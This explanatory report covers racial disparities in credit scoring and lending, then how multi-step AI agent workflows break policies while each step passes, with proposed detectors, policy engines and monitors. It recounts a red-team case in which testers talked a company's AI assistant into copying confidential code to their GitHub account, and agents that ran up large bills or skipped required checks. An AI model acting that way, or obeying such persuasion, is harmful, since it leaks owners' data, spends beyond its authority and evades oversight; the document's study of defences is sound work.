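This case is better described as one faulty stage whose error the next stage passed on, much like the health-cost algorithm, than as a composition failure. Each stage did follow its rule, since the risk model left out race and sex, as the law requires, and the platform priced loans by estimated risk. But an auditor could have found the fault in the risk model by comparing predicted with actual defaults for each group, without looking at prices.

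A test of overall accuracy would probably have missed the problem. Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected the errors for each group, but raised its chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer only from 66.5% to 66.7%. The correction would also have lowered approval rates for Black applicants by about three percentage points and raised their interest rates by 0.8 percentage points. It would have been illegal anyway, according to Coots and colleagues, because lenders may not use race or sex in these decisions.

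### Errors that start in the credit score

The error can begin before an application reaches the lender. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people. A lender that treats all applicants who score 650 alike will therefore underestimate the risk that its Black applicants will fall behind, as the fintech platform apparently did.

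Another test suggests the opposite bias. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, the same research project found that Black and Hispanic people with spotless repayment histories, both before and after they were scored, received lower scores than similar White people. Both results can be true. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A will repay, and 40 of 100 in group B. A model gives a high score to 48 of A's repayers and 12 of its defaulters, and to 28 of B's repayers and 12 of its defaulters. Among high scorers, 20% of group A and 30% of group B default, so the score is too generous to group B. But 80% of A's repayers got a high score and only 70% of B's did, so the score is too harsh on B's repayers. An auditor has to decide which of these measures matters before calling the score biased.

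An audit's result also depends on how the auditor identifies race. The company behind this score had estimated race from postcodes and reported no racial bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the use of postcodes. Coots and colleagues also estimated race, and warn that the true gaps at the fintech platform may be larger than those they measured.

### Car loans from application to default

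Butler and colleagues followed people through most of the process. They matched credit bureau files to mortgage records, which include race, for about 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017. Lenders don't publish car loan applications, so the researchers used a lender's credit check as a sign that someone had applied, then looked for a new car loan in the same year. As in the earlier college example, an applicant needs only one approval, so they counted a loan from any lender as a success.

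Black and Hispanic applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to get a loan than White applicants with similar finances. Without the controls for credit quality, the gap was 4.5 points. Those who got a loan paid 0.7 percentage points more interest, which cost the average minority borrower $410. Among borrowers with weak credit, minority borrowers defaulted 2.3 points less, though they should have defaulted more if hidden risk explained the higher prices. The published version, *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (2023), has the same main numbers for approval and interest rates.

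A 1.5-point gap in approval rates would easily pass a four-fifths test. If lenders approve 60% of White applicants and 58.5% of minority applicants, the ratio is 0.975, well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet Butler and colleagues estimate that the gap means minority applicants miss out on more than 80,000 loans a year.

The price gap seems to come mostly from one stage, the dealer's markup. Lanning, in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that differences in markups accounted for almost all of the disparities in interest rates on dealer-arranged loans, so an audit of the lenders' minimum rates would have found little. When the US consumer finance regulator began holding lenders responsible for these disparities in 2013, the extra interest that minority borrowers paid fell from 0.84 to 0.35 percentage points. Their approval rates didn't fall, so lenders evidently hadn't needed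 the extra interest to make the loans worthwhile. Butler and colleagues also found that the same applicants did no worse than others with credit card companies, which mostly automate their decisions.

These results have limits. Someone who turned down a bad offer looks the same in the data as someone who received none. Everyone in the sample also had a mortgage at some point, so their credit was better than average. But the fall in the price gap after 2013 is hard to explain unless dealers' discretion had caused much of the gap.

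Mortgages show a different pattern, in which most of the disparity is already in the applicants' finances. Many applications go through a race-blind automated system before the lender decides. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that minority applicants were less likely to get the system's approval and tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to what they owned. Measurable risk explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals, and risk factors missing from the researchers' data explained at least part of the remaining one to two percentage points. The disparity violates demographic parity, but not a rule that allows differences based on creditworthiness.

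There is only weak evidence that acceptable stages within a single application combined to produce an unacceptable disparity. In the fintech and car loan studies, researchers traced much of the disparity to a particular stage that was at fault.

### When one loan changes the next score

Effects can also build up over several loans through a separate mechanism, even when no estimate is wrong. A lender's decision changes the borrower's credit record, which the next lender then uses.

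*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies what fairness rules do in such a loop. In its simulation, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. On average, a loan raises the score of someone with a 70% chance of repaying by 7.5 points, but lowers the score of someone with a 60% chance by 15. The break-even chance is two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank profits on average only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. Loans to people between these two thresholds lose the bank money on average but raise the borrowers' scores, while loans to people below two-thirds hurt both the bank and the borrowers.

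A fairness rule can lower the credit scores of the group it is meant to help. Using US credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues found that requiring equal approval rates led the bank to lend to so many Black applicants with poor chances of repaying that their average score fell. Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, did not have this effect. Equal approval rates did not have it either when a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, because the bank then lent more cautiously. Each lending decision could therefore follow the equal-approval rule and still make it harder for the group to get loans later.

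The simulation assumed that a rejection does not affect a person's score. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a rejection can lead the person to apply elsewhere, with each new credit check lowering the score further.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes such a penalty and finds that fairer lending can sometimes help both the bank and its applicants. Accepting people just below the cutoff costs the bank little, and those who repay come back with better scores. In a simulation where each rejection lowered an applicant's score by 50 points, a cutoff of about 655 for Black applicants was best for the bank at first. Lowering it to about 580, while leaving the cutoff for White applicants unchanged, reduced both rejections and the bank's later losses. But when the fairness rule also let the bank close the gap by rejecting more White applicants,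 the bank's later losses were lowest if it ignored fairness.

Valdrighi and colleagues also describe how tracking only accuracy can mislead an auditor. In an extreme version where scores could fall after a default but never rise, Black applicants became less creditworthy, so more of the bank's rejections were correct and its accuracy improved.

Both papers simulate one round of lending and set the size of the score changes themselves, so they can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2016), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, measured part of the loop at a British lender whose small loans cost more than 700% a year on average. The lender assigned new applicants to loan officers roughly at random, and some officers approved more people than others, so the researchers could separate the effect of a loan from the traits of people who take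 one. Taking a loan lowered the average applicant's credit score by 4.7%, or about 25 points, in the same quarter, although repayment had not got worse. The later journal version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2020), reports that borrowers also got less credit from banks afterwards, even though the loan had no effect on whether they repaid later debts. (The 2016 draft had found more defaults.) People whom lenders already considered high-risk saw no such effects.

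This is the best evidence in lending for something close to a composition failure. The loan officer may approve the loan for good reasons, the scoring company can point out that people who take such loans are riskier on average, and a bank can reasonably rely on the score. But two equally risky people may get different access to credit because they met different loan officers. One can still blame the scoring model for treating the loan as a sign of risk. The study also covers only one lender's customers and doesn't examine disparities between racial groups.

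If the loop steadily widened racial gaps, the gap in credit scores should grow with age. Bakker and colleagues found a gap between Black and White Americans of 95 points at age 25 and 92 points at age 60. Those figures compare different generations, but the researchers also followed one group of young adults for twelve years, and the gap between those with fairly low and fairly high scores shrank from 134 points to 122. Much of the racial gap comes from payments missed early in adulthood, most often on phone, television and energy bills, so it starts largely outside the loan market. Lenders' decisions may still keep it from closing. To check, an auditor would have to follow the same people across lenders for years, including those whom lenders rejected, and no single lender's files contain that history.

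## Four ways a workflow can break a rule while every step passes

In most of the lending cases, researchers could trace the harm to one stage. Composition failures have no such stage, and Kurady and colleagues sort them into four types: authority creep, threshold laundering, cumulative sum violations and context collapse. Each type needs a different repair. Most of their examples come from commercial underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a business and at what price. Insurers such as AIG and Allianz have announced that they use AI in this work.

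### Authority creep

Suppose an insurer's policy is to escalate any account with three or more material exceptions (significant departures from its guidelines). Several automated steps prepare the file, then a gate counts the exceptions.

| Step | What happens | Exceptions left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Flags an expired certificate, two locations listed under one address, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in floor area | 4 |
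| Address clean-up | Concludes that the two locations are the same property | 3 |
| Claims matching | Matches the past loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate | 2 |
| Materiality | Judges the floor-area discrepancy too small to matter | 1 |

The gate compares one with three and lets the account through. It applies its rule correctly to the number it receives, and the insurer authorised every earlier step. But together those steps determined whether a senior person would look at the account, and the insurer had not authorised any of them to decide that.

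It is hard to blame any one step. Whichever of the three clean-up steps runs second takes the count from three exceptions to two, which is too few for the gate to escalate the account. Here that step was claims matching, but it would have been materiality if materiality had run before claims matching. The order depends only on how someone scheduled the steps. If the insurer removed any one of them, the other two would still leave only two exceptions, and the gate still wouldn't escalate the account. If only one of the steps had run, three exceptions would have remained and the gate would have worked.

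Kurady and colleagues distinguish judgement calls from corrections. Deleting one copy of a record that was duplicated by a technical fault is a correction, because there is only one right answer. Authority creep requires judgement calls, where a reasonable person could have decided otherwise. By this standard, their example is weak. If the two locations really are one property and the past loss really is a duplicate, the account only ever had two exceptions, and the gate gave the correct result. The policy is broken only if at least two of the three removals were judgement calls. The clearest judgement call in the paper is the one about floor area, and even that is doubtful, since the discrepancy was within the policy's 5% tolerance.

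The mechanism is still plausible. It requires a gate that counts something, earlier steps that are allowed to merge or dismiss the things it counts, and no way for the gate to check the original list. An insurer that refers claims to its fraud investigators when there are two warning signs could have the same problem.

### Threshold laundering

Under another policy, the insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in losses over the past five years to an underwriting manager before quoting a price. The first document to arrive shows losses of $210,000. Because this is below the limit, the gate sends the account for an automatic quote. Then a second document arrives, showing a closed claim for $75,000 from the same five years. An agent reads it correctly and adds the claim to the account. The total is now $285,000, but the gate has already run, and the insurer quotes a price without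 a referral.

Nobody in the example is hiding anything, though the word "laundering" suggests otherwise. The gate had the limit but not the final total, which came from an agent that didn't have the limit.

Running the gate after all the documents have arrived would solve this case but not every case, because a workflow may limit several quantities that become final at different times, such as losses after intake, the premium after pricing and the amount insured after the last change to the policy. Kurady and colleagues go too far when they argue that no single position is late enough for all of them, since a gate immediately before the insurer commits itself comes after all three. But that gate would need every total and every rule, which would make it a trajectory-level check rather than a step-level check moved later.

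Waiting until the end to check can also cause problems. The referral gate determines whether a manager sees the account before it gets a quote, so if the gate runs only at the end, the insurer may have to withdraw a price it has already offered. A check at the end wouldn't keep the purchasing agent within its daily limit, because each order spends money immediately. In the authority creep example, the gate already runs last, but it receives the wrong count.

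Kurady and colleagues propose repeating the check on the committed value, which is the value the insurer finally acts on. The early gate can stay, since it routes most accounts correctly. The workflow could also rerun the check each time a new document changes the total, which would catch the $75,000 claim as soon as it arrived.

### Cumulative sum violations

In a cumulative sum violation, no gate checks the total, so there is no check to rerun. The three purchases of $90 are the simplest case. The total can also combine different things. Suppose a lender gives a loan application risk points for income, for the amount requested and for existing debt, with a limit of 40 points on each. Its policy also requires a person to review any application with more than 100 points in total. An application with 38, 35 and 36 points passes all three checks. Its total is 109, but nobody reviews it if no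 step adds up the points.

Kurady and colleagues compare this with US law on structuring, which forbids people to split up transactions to evade reporting requirements. The law covers related transactions as a group, because each may be unremarkable alone. The comparison is imperfect, since structuring involves an intention to evade, while an agent can exceed a total without that intention.

A company can tell a cumulative sum violation from threshold laundering by asking whether any step compares the total with the limit. If a step does so too early, the company needs to repeat the check later. If no step does, the company has to write a new check and decide what to count. A daily limit might apply to one agent, one department or the whole company, and the new check has to include every purchase the limit covers.

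### Context collapse

Some policies require a person to review an account before the insurer accepts it. A submission may contain emails, forms, claims records and inspection reports. No later step reads all of it, so each step summarises what it received for the next.

In the paper's example, the intake step records five facts that matter. The type of business is ambiguous, and the possible classes have very different rates. Nobody has verified the sprinkler certificate. A large past loss is under investigation, there was a gap in cover between earlier insurers, and the broker mentions a pending lawsuit.

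The next step drops the sprinkler certificate because outside data already provide a fire-protection class. A later step drops the gap in cover and the lawsuit because the pricing formula has no input for either. It records the past loss as $180,000 but omits that the loss is under investigation. Of the five facts, only the ambiguous type of business reaches the underwriter intact. The underwriter reads the file carefully and approves it, although the full submission supported a referral.

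A checker that compares each summary with the one before it would find nothing false. More careful reviewers wouldn't help much either, because they can't question facts they never received. A company could require each summary to preserve the facts and lead to the same decision as the text it summarizes, but checking this would mean deciding the case from both texts at every hand-off, and a company that could do that wouldn't need the summaries.

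Kurady and colleagues cite *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that summaries can change decisions. The study used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers of large US companies discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. One language model summarised each text in a fixed number of bullet points, at about 4% of its original length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects were bad, neutral or good.

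The judging models changed their decision 7.0% of the time when they reread the same filing and 31.5% of the time when they read a summary by GPT-5.4-mini instead. For earnings calls, the figures were 5.7% and 24.9%. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed the decision, the original decision returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in only 16–19%, so losing context seems to explain part of the effect.

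Longer summaries may not solve the problem. Kurady and colleagues cite the study as showing that the number of changed decisions barely changes as summaries get longer. Lee and colleagues more cautiously report that, in a smaller test with 5 to 40 bullet points, longer summaries changed the judging model's probabilities less, but its decisions still changed much more often than on a second reading.

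Asking the summarising model to keep the caveats took little effort and lowered the rate for filings from 31.5% to 21.2%, though the improvement for earnings calls was small. In a more elaborate method, two models wrote summaries, and an agent checked their disagreements against the original before choosing one. This lowered the rate for filings to 19.5%, which was not significantly better than asking for caveats. The agent worked best when it could only choose between the summaries, because in early tests its edits tended to remove context.

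The study supports only part of the insurance example. It tested single summaries rather than a chain of them, and its readers were AI models rather than human underwriters. Small losses could reasonably be expected to accumulate over several hand-offs, but the study didn't test this. A changed decision also isn't always a worse one. In a commercial forecasting product, predictions of share returns were less accurate with ordinary summaries than with the full documents, but slightly more accurate with the summaries the agent chose.

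### Finding the type and choosing a repair

The signs in the table are ones a company can look for in the records of finished runs.

| Type | Sign | Evidence to keep | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Several steps removed items before a gate counted them | Every removed item, with the step and the reason | Trace the count back to the original items |
| Threshold laundering | The value changed after the gate ran | The checked value, the committed value and what changed it | Check the committed value again |
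| Cumulative sum | A policy limits a total that no step calculates | Every amount, and whom or what the limit covers | Add a gate for the total |
| Context collapse | The reviewer's file and the original support different decisions | The original submission and the file the reviewer read | Decide again from the original |

A company can look for most of these weaknesses before it runs the workflow. For each limit in its policies, it can list the steps that change the limited quantity and mark where a gate checks it. If no gate checks the quantity, or a step can change it after the check, the workflow can break the limit. The company should also look for gates that depend on a count other steps can edit, and for people who approve cases from summaries.

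To trace a count back, the gate could count the exceptions that remain plus those that earlier steps removed by a judgement call. If it counted every removed exception, it would escalate many accounts whose exceptions were simple errors. In the example, one of the four exceptions remains, so the gate would escalate the account if at least two of the three removals were judgement calls. Something other than the step that removed an exception should decide whether the removal was a judgement call.

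The four types don't cover every composition failure. The agent that emailed a market summary based on confidential prices didn't shrink a count, exceed a total or mislead a reviewer. Kurady and colleagues propose a detector that would flag violations outside the four types for further analysis.

### The proposed detector and how it can fail

The detector first collects every event in a run, including tool calls, approvals, retries and hand-offs, into an ordered log. It uses the log to reconstruct the case, then checks the case against the rules for single steps and for the whole workflow. If every step followed its own rule but the workflow broke one, the detector looks for the type of violation and the part of the workflow responsible.

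The detector must always check the whole run when a rule applies to the whole run. It must also recalculate totals and counts from the original evidence, not from figures that earlier steps produced. For the insurance account, it would add up the losses in both documents and compare the total, $285,000, with the limit.

A full log can also reveal failures that did no harm. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that skip a required check but reach the correct result because the circumstances were favourable. A company that examines only the final result will miss the skipped check, and the next time an agent skips one, the result may be wrong.

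The detector can only check records the workflow keeps. If claims matching deletes the past loss rather than marking it as a duplicate, nobody can later check whether it really was a duplicate. So before buying or building a detector, a company should make sure its agents mark evidence as removed instead of deleting it.

Violations are harder to detect when a rule requires judgement. To recount material exceptions, the detector needs a way to determine which discrepancies are material, and it may use a language model for this. If that model resembles the one in the workflow, both may wrongly classify the same floor-area discrepancy as immaterial for the same reason. The detector then gets the same count as the workflow and reports no violation. Kurady and colleagues say that the detector's judge must be independent of the workflow's and must rely on the text of the policy, not on patterns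 from past decisions, but they offer no test of how independent two models are in practice. Where possible, replacing the judgement with a definition is safer, such as a percentage above which a discrepancy always counts as material.

Even a simple sum can be wrong if the detector misreads the documents. Suppose the true losses total $210,000, but one $50,000 claim appears in two documents under different numbers. A detector that counts it twice gets $260,000 and raises a false alarm. If it gives a claim the wrong date, it may leave out a loss that belongs in the five-year period. Totals also go wrong when one customer appears under several names.

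The log may be incomplete because an outside tool didn't report what it did, or because an agent relied on something in its memory that it didn't record as an event. If two systems' clocks disagree, the detector may be unable to determine whether the $75,000 claim arrived before or after the gate ran. In such cases, the detector should report that it can't reach a verdict rather than that the run was compliant.

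Keeping all this evidence costs money, and so does recalculating every limited quantity before each commitment. Context collapse is the most expensive type to check, because deciding a case again from the original submission costs nearly as much as deciding it without automation. A company could re-decide a random sample of cases this way to estimate how often the summaries change the decision, but it would miss most individual errors.

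### Cases from deployed systems

Kurady and colleagues constructed their examples and report no experiments, detection rates or false alarm rates. Three of the four have email addresses at RunCtrl, apparently a company whose business is controlling AI agents, so they may have a commercial interest in the problem. The arithmetic in the examples, which anyone can check, is enough to show that these failures are possible, but not how common they are or how many the detector would catch.

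The closest published cases involve runaway spending, which resembles a cumulative sum violation. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security business. A financial company had an agent that corrected discrepancies in its accounts. When the tool it used to format records failed on a corrupted entry, the agent kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other programs, at a cost of about $50,000. No attacker was involved, and a cap on the total would have stopped the agent much earlier. But the tool failure means that not every step worked correctly, and the account mentions no spending limit that the agent broke.

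*Vinod Khosla wanted 'every available dollar' of Runlayer's funding round* (Lazarus, 2026) describes a case with a limit, a company's annual budget for AI computing, which an agent running in a loop used up in one weekend. This may be a real cumulative sum violation, but the article gives it one sentence and does not report whether each call passed a check. The company was also a customer of Runlayer, which sells controls for agents.

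A third case fits less well. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that an agent rented five large servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. The agent had no cost limit to exceed and needed nobody's approval. Renting even one of those servers was also a mistake that a check on single steps could have caught.

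Mandiant's security testers deliberately produced a clearer composition failure, though it fits none of the four types. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* that the testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The assistant then copied confidential code to an account the testers controlled on GitHub, a website for storing code. It had permission to handle the code, and GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites. Kurady and colleagues leave out such attacks because they study failures that arise in ordinary work.

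Larger collections of cases don't show how common the four types are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker, but that total alone doesn't separate composition failures from ordinary mistakes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures described in research papers with those in software developers' records on GitHub, and warns that differences between the two sources may not reflect how common the failures are.

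This caution applies especially here because some types are much easier to notice than others. A company will probably notice a $50,000 bill, but an insurer may never learn that it broke its own rule by automatically quoting an account that should have gone to a manager, because that account looks like any other. To check, the insurer could take last year's automatic quotes, add up the losses on file when it issued each one, and count how many had totals above $250,000.

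## Writing and enforcing rules over an agent's whole path

To prevent such quotes, an insurer needs a rule that a program can evaluate before the agent acts. Policy manuals rarely contain one. A manual might say, "Staff must get approval before sending confidential data outside the company." A program can't apply that sentence until somebody has decided which tool calls send data outside, which files and databases are confidential, whose approval counts, and what happens if there is none. The list of tool calls determines when the check runs. The definitions of confidential data and valid approval determine what the program has to keep track of, such as whether the agent has read anything confidential and whether a person has approved this particular message.

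### A score for each proposed action

Kaptein and colleagues give such rules a general form. They treat a policy as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ), where A is the agent, P is its path so far, s* is the action it proposes and Σ is the set of records the company shares across its agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. The proposed action includes its inputs, such as the text and address of an email, but not its result, because the action hasn't happened yet.

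The function must be deterministic so that an auditor can recompute any past decision from the log. A policy can still use an AI model's output, but the call to that model then becomes a step on the path.

A permission list is a policy that uses few of its inputs. It returns 0 if the agent may use the tool and 1 if it may not, regardless of what the agent did earlier or what the email contains. A company can therefore write its permission list as a policy, but a permission list can't express the rule "no outside emails after reading customer prices".

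An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a policy in this sense, because nothing evaluates it. Telling an agent never to email customer data makes such an email less likely, but doesn't block it if the agent proposes one anyway.

### An email to an outside address

Suppose a company grades its data from 0 to 4. A high-risk agent has read data at level 3 and now proposes an email to an outside address, which nobody has approved. Two of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues describe apply here. The data exfiltration policy divides the highest level the agent has read by the top of the scale, which gives 3/4 = 0.75. The approval policy returns 1 because the path contains no approval. The program that evaluates the policies, which they call the policy engine, combines the scores into the probability that the email violates at least one policy:

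1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 1) = 1

The company chooses the scores at which the engine allows an action, pauses the run or blocks the action. Here the engine might pause and ask a person. If the person approves, the approval becomes a step on the path and the approval policy returns 0. The exfiltration policy still returns 0.75 because approval doesn't affect it, so the combined score falls only to 1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0) = 0.75. A company that blocks everything above 0.7 would therefore block an email that a person had just approved.

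The engine doesn't have to reread the path to calculate any of this. For each run, it can keep a small record of the highest sensitivity level so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps. Updating these values takes no longer at step 4,000 than at step 4. Like the running total for the daily spending limit, the record is enough as long as it holds everything the policies depend on.

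But a record this small can make the policies too crude. Under the approval policy as Kaptein and colleagues define it, one approval anywhere on the path is enough, so once a person has approved one email, the agent can send a different file to a different address. A safer record would store what the person approved and for whom. The sensitivity level can make a policy too strict, because it never falls during a run. After reading one level-3 file, the agent gets a score of 0.75 for every outside email, including one that books a table for lunch.

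### Blocking beforehand and logging afterwards

To prevent a violation, an engine has to evaluate an action before it happens, because reading the logs later can only reveal a violation that has already occurred. Kaptein and colleagues regard logging as the fallback for companies that use an outside agent service and receive its logs but can't intercept its actions. Blocking works only if every action has to pass through the engine, since an agent whose own code decides whether to call the engine can skip the call.

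A company that blocks actions also has to decide whether its agents stop or carry on unchecked when the engine breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantee.

Logging is also a good way to introduce a new rule. The company can run the rule for a few weeks without blocking anything, review the actions it would have blocked, and turn on enforcement once those look right.

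### How far to trust the scores

The combining formula is correct only if the policies are independent, meaning that violating one doesn't change the probability of violating another. If ten policies each give an action a score of 0.1, the formula returns 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, which is high enough for many companies to block the action. But if all ten scores are due to the same doubtful attachment, the true probability may be only 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues list as an open problem that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

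Assuming independence can also understate the risk. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes an agent that is about to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message contains confidential information and 0.25 that the second does. A monitor that checks each message separately against a threshold of 0.50 flags neither. Assuming independence, the probability that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59. The true probability could be as low as 0.45, if the second message is confidential only when the first one is, or as high as 0.70, if they are never both confidential.

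Solko-Breslin and colleagues have the monitor use the highest probability consistent with the scores, so that it never understates the risk. For two messages, this is simple addition. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the length of the run, so for long runs they use a faster approximation that may overstate the risk and so block more harmless actions. They also have to assume that an attacker can't make the classifier less accurate.

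A different problem affects the risk budget, the expected number of rule-breaking tasks a company will accept at any moment. Kaptein and colleagues compare the budget with the sum of the scores at the final step of each task. In the example, suppose the agent sends the approved email at a score of 0.75, saves a note in its own folder and finishes. Saving a note sends nothing outside, so both policies return 0 at the final step and the email's 0.75 is not counted. If the engine had instead blocked the email at a score of 1 and ended the task, that score would have stayed in the total and used up the budget, although no data had left the company. It would make more sense to carry forward the highest score among the actions the engine allowed.

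The scores are not yet real probabilities either. Level 3 on a scale of 4 gives 0.75, but nobody has shown that three in four such emails break a rule. Checking this would take many recorded runs with the violations marked. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment, and two of them are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. For now, that engine treats the scores as measures of severity.

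Much of this matters less in practice, because they expect most policies to be yes-or-no rules. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula returns 1 exactly when the action breaks at least one rule, with no need to assume independence.

### Languages for yes-or-no rules

Several groups have built languages for writing such rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the program asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. The program can also stop the run, carry out a prepared action or have the agent's model reconsider. Conditions can refer to earlier steps, but most of the published examples depend only on the current action or situation. The transfer rule, for instance, checks only the current recipient, so it would allow any number of payments to relatives.

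AWS, Amazon's cloud business, designed its language Dogwood for rules about what happened earlier. Under AWS's older language, Cedar, the same request always gets the same result, whatever came before it, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). A Dogwood rule can also depend on whether something happened within a given period, how often it happened, or the total of the amounts involved.

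AWS's *Temporal policies* documentation gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone has approved a sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. This is better than a record that contains only "approved", but the rule as written allows the same approval to be used more than once. An agent with approval to sell 100 shares could sell 100 shares five times within the hour, because each sale would match the approval. Even a rule about the path can therefore let through a composition failure, and the company would need a second condition that counts the sales.

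A single word in a rule can decide whether it works. In an example that InfoQ retells, an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. If the cap applies to completed transfers, all three are allowed because none has completed yet, but if it applies to requested transfers, the third is blocked. This is the same race condition as in the purchasing example, except that here the program applies the rule correctly and the mistake is in the rule.

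Dogwood can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session. In August 2026, support for periods tied to the clock, such as a calendar day, was still planned. A company that wants a daily limit of $250 could instead limit spending to $250 in any 24 hours. That guarantees the daily limit within a session, but it would also stop an agent that spent $200 on Monday evening from spending $100 on Tuesday morning. The automatic analysis that AWS offers for Cedar rules is also unavailable for rules about history.

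A general-purpose assistant needs different rules for each task. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes them using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read any email or web page in which an attacker could have planted instructions. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must read the list of invoices before paying, and it can pay only Acme and only an amount on that list. A program tracks the agent's progress and the results it has received, much like Schneider's two-state monitor but with more states and a memory for data.

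Rules written by language models can block too much or too little. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, for a rule against harmful pouring by a household robot. The rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Another rule, meant to protect important system files, covered only the files named in the examples. Tiffany and colleagues used much newer models, which still had to guess what the data would look like. One rule required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database entry was "London Luxury", so the rule blocked a legitimate action.

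### Contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses contracts that pair an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. For the purchasing agent, the assumption could be that shops report the full price, and the guarantee that the day's total stays within $250. If the company's bill comes to $270, the report shows whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. If a shop added delivery charges afterwards, the assumption failed, and changing the agent won't help. When an assumption depends on something that happens later, the company can't tell which one failed until the run is over.

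The program checks each contract before a tool call goes ahead. It can block the call, replace it with a safer one or refer it to a person. The company can use the same contracts to evaluate recorded runs.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates hard limits from soft ones. An agent may break a soft limit if it repairs the damage within a set window, using corrective actions specified in the contract. The daily spending limit would be hard, while the rule that every order needs a cost code could be soft. With soft limits, the company doesn't have to stop a run over every slip, but they suit only mistakes the agent can undo, which excludes sending an email.

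### Following the data

A company can use data-flow tracking to stop an email like the market summary. The tracking attaches labels such as "public" or "sensitive" to files, and the labels follow the data whenever it moves.

*Tether* gives an example with three commands. The agent uploads a public status report to an outside site, which the policy allows. It then copies a sensitive inventory into the report, which is also allowed, but the report is now labeled "sensitive". When the agent repeats the first command exactly, the monitor refuses it. No check based only on the command could distinguish the two uploads, by the pair test.

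The monitor works out what a command does by running it in a temporary copy of the file system, rather than relying on the command's text. It holds back any network requests and records which files the command opens. If the policy allows everything that happened, the monitor makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them. Running the command exposes an upload even if it is hidden inside a script. But the monitor can't follow individual pieces of data, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, the monitor treats the second as containing data from the first.

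The same caution has greater drawbacks with language models. Once a model has read a confidential row, it is very hard to tell whether a later sentence draws on it. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), therefore gives each of the model's outputs the labels of everything in its input. This would catch the market summary, but it would also mark the agent's next email as confidential, even if it was about lunch. The paper mentions a more permissive method, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and has the model rewrite it using only those. A company that wants to publish averages of its prices would also need an approved way to remove the label.

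Labels can also miss influence. A web page may lead an agent to choose a different tool even if the agent copies none of its text, or the agent may store information and use it much later. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for such connections only after a run has finished, so it can't block any actions. In 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the flows from a source to a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. On a score that combines these two measures, it reached 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The researchers built the test themselves, around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find.

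Once a program has this information, rules can refer to it directly. The language in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets a rule cover everything an action depends on, however many steps back.

### What blocking costs

| System and test | Harm prevented | Harmless work lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | No hazardous tasks completed (up to 79% in some categories without rules) | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1 ms per check |
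| Tiffany and colleagues, 97 short tasks | 93–95% of attacks | 1 to 5 fewer tasks completed | 43–100 s to write the rules |
| Tiffany and colleagues, 108 long tasks | 65% of attacks | Success rate within 4% of an unrestricted agent's | 148 s to write the rules |
| *Tether*, coding and system administration | All 344 harmful runs | 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs blocked | Slowed the tests; no figure given |

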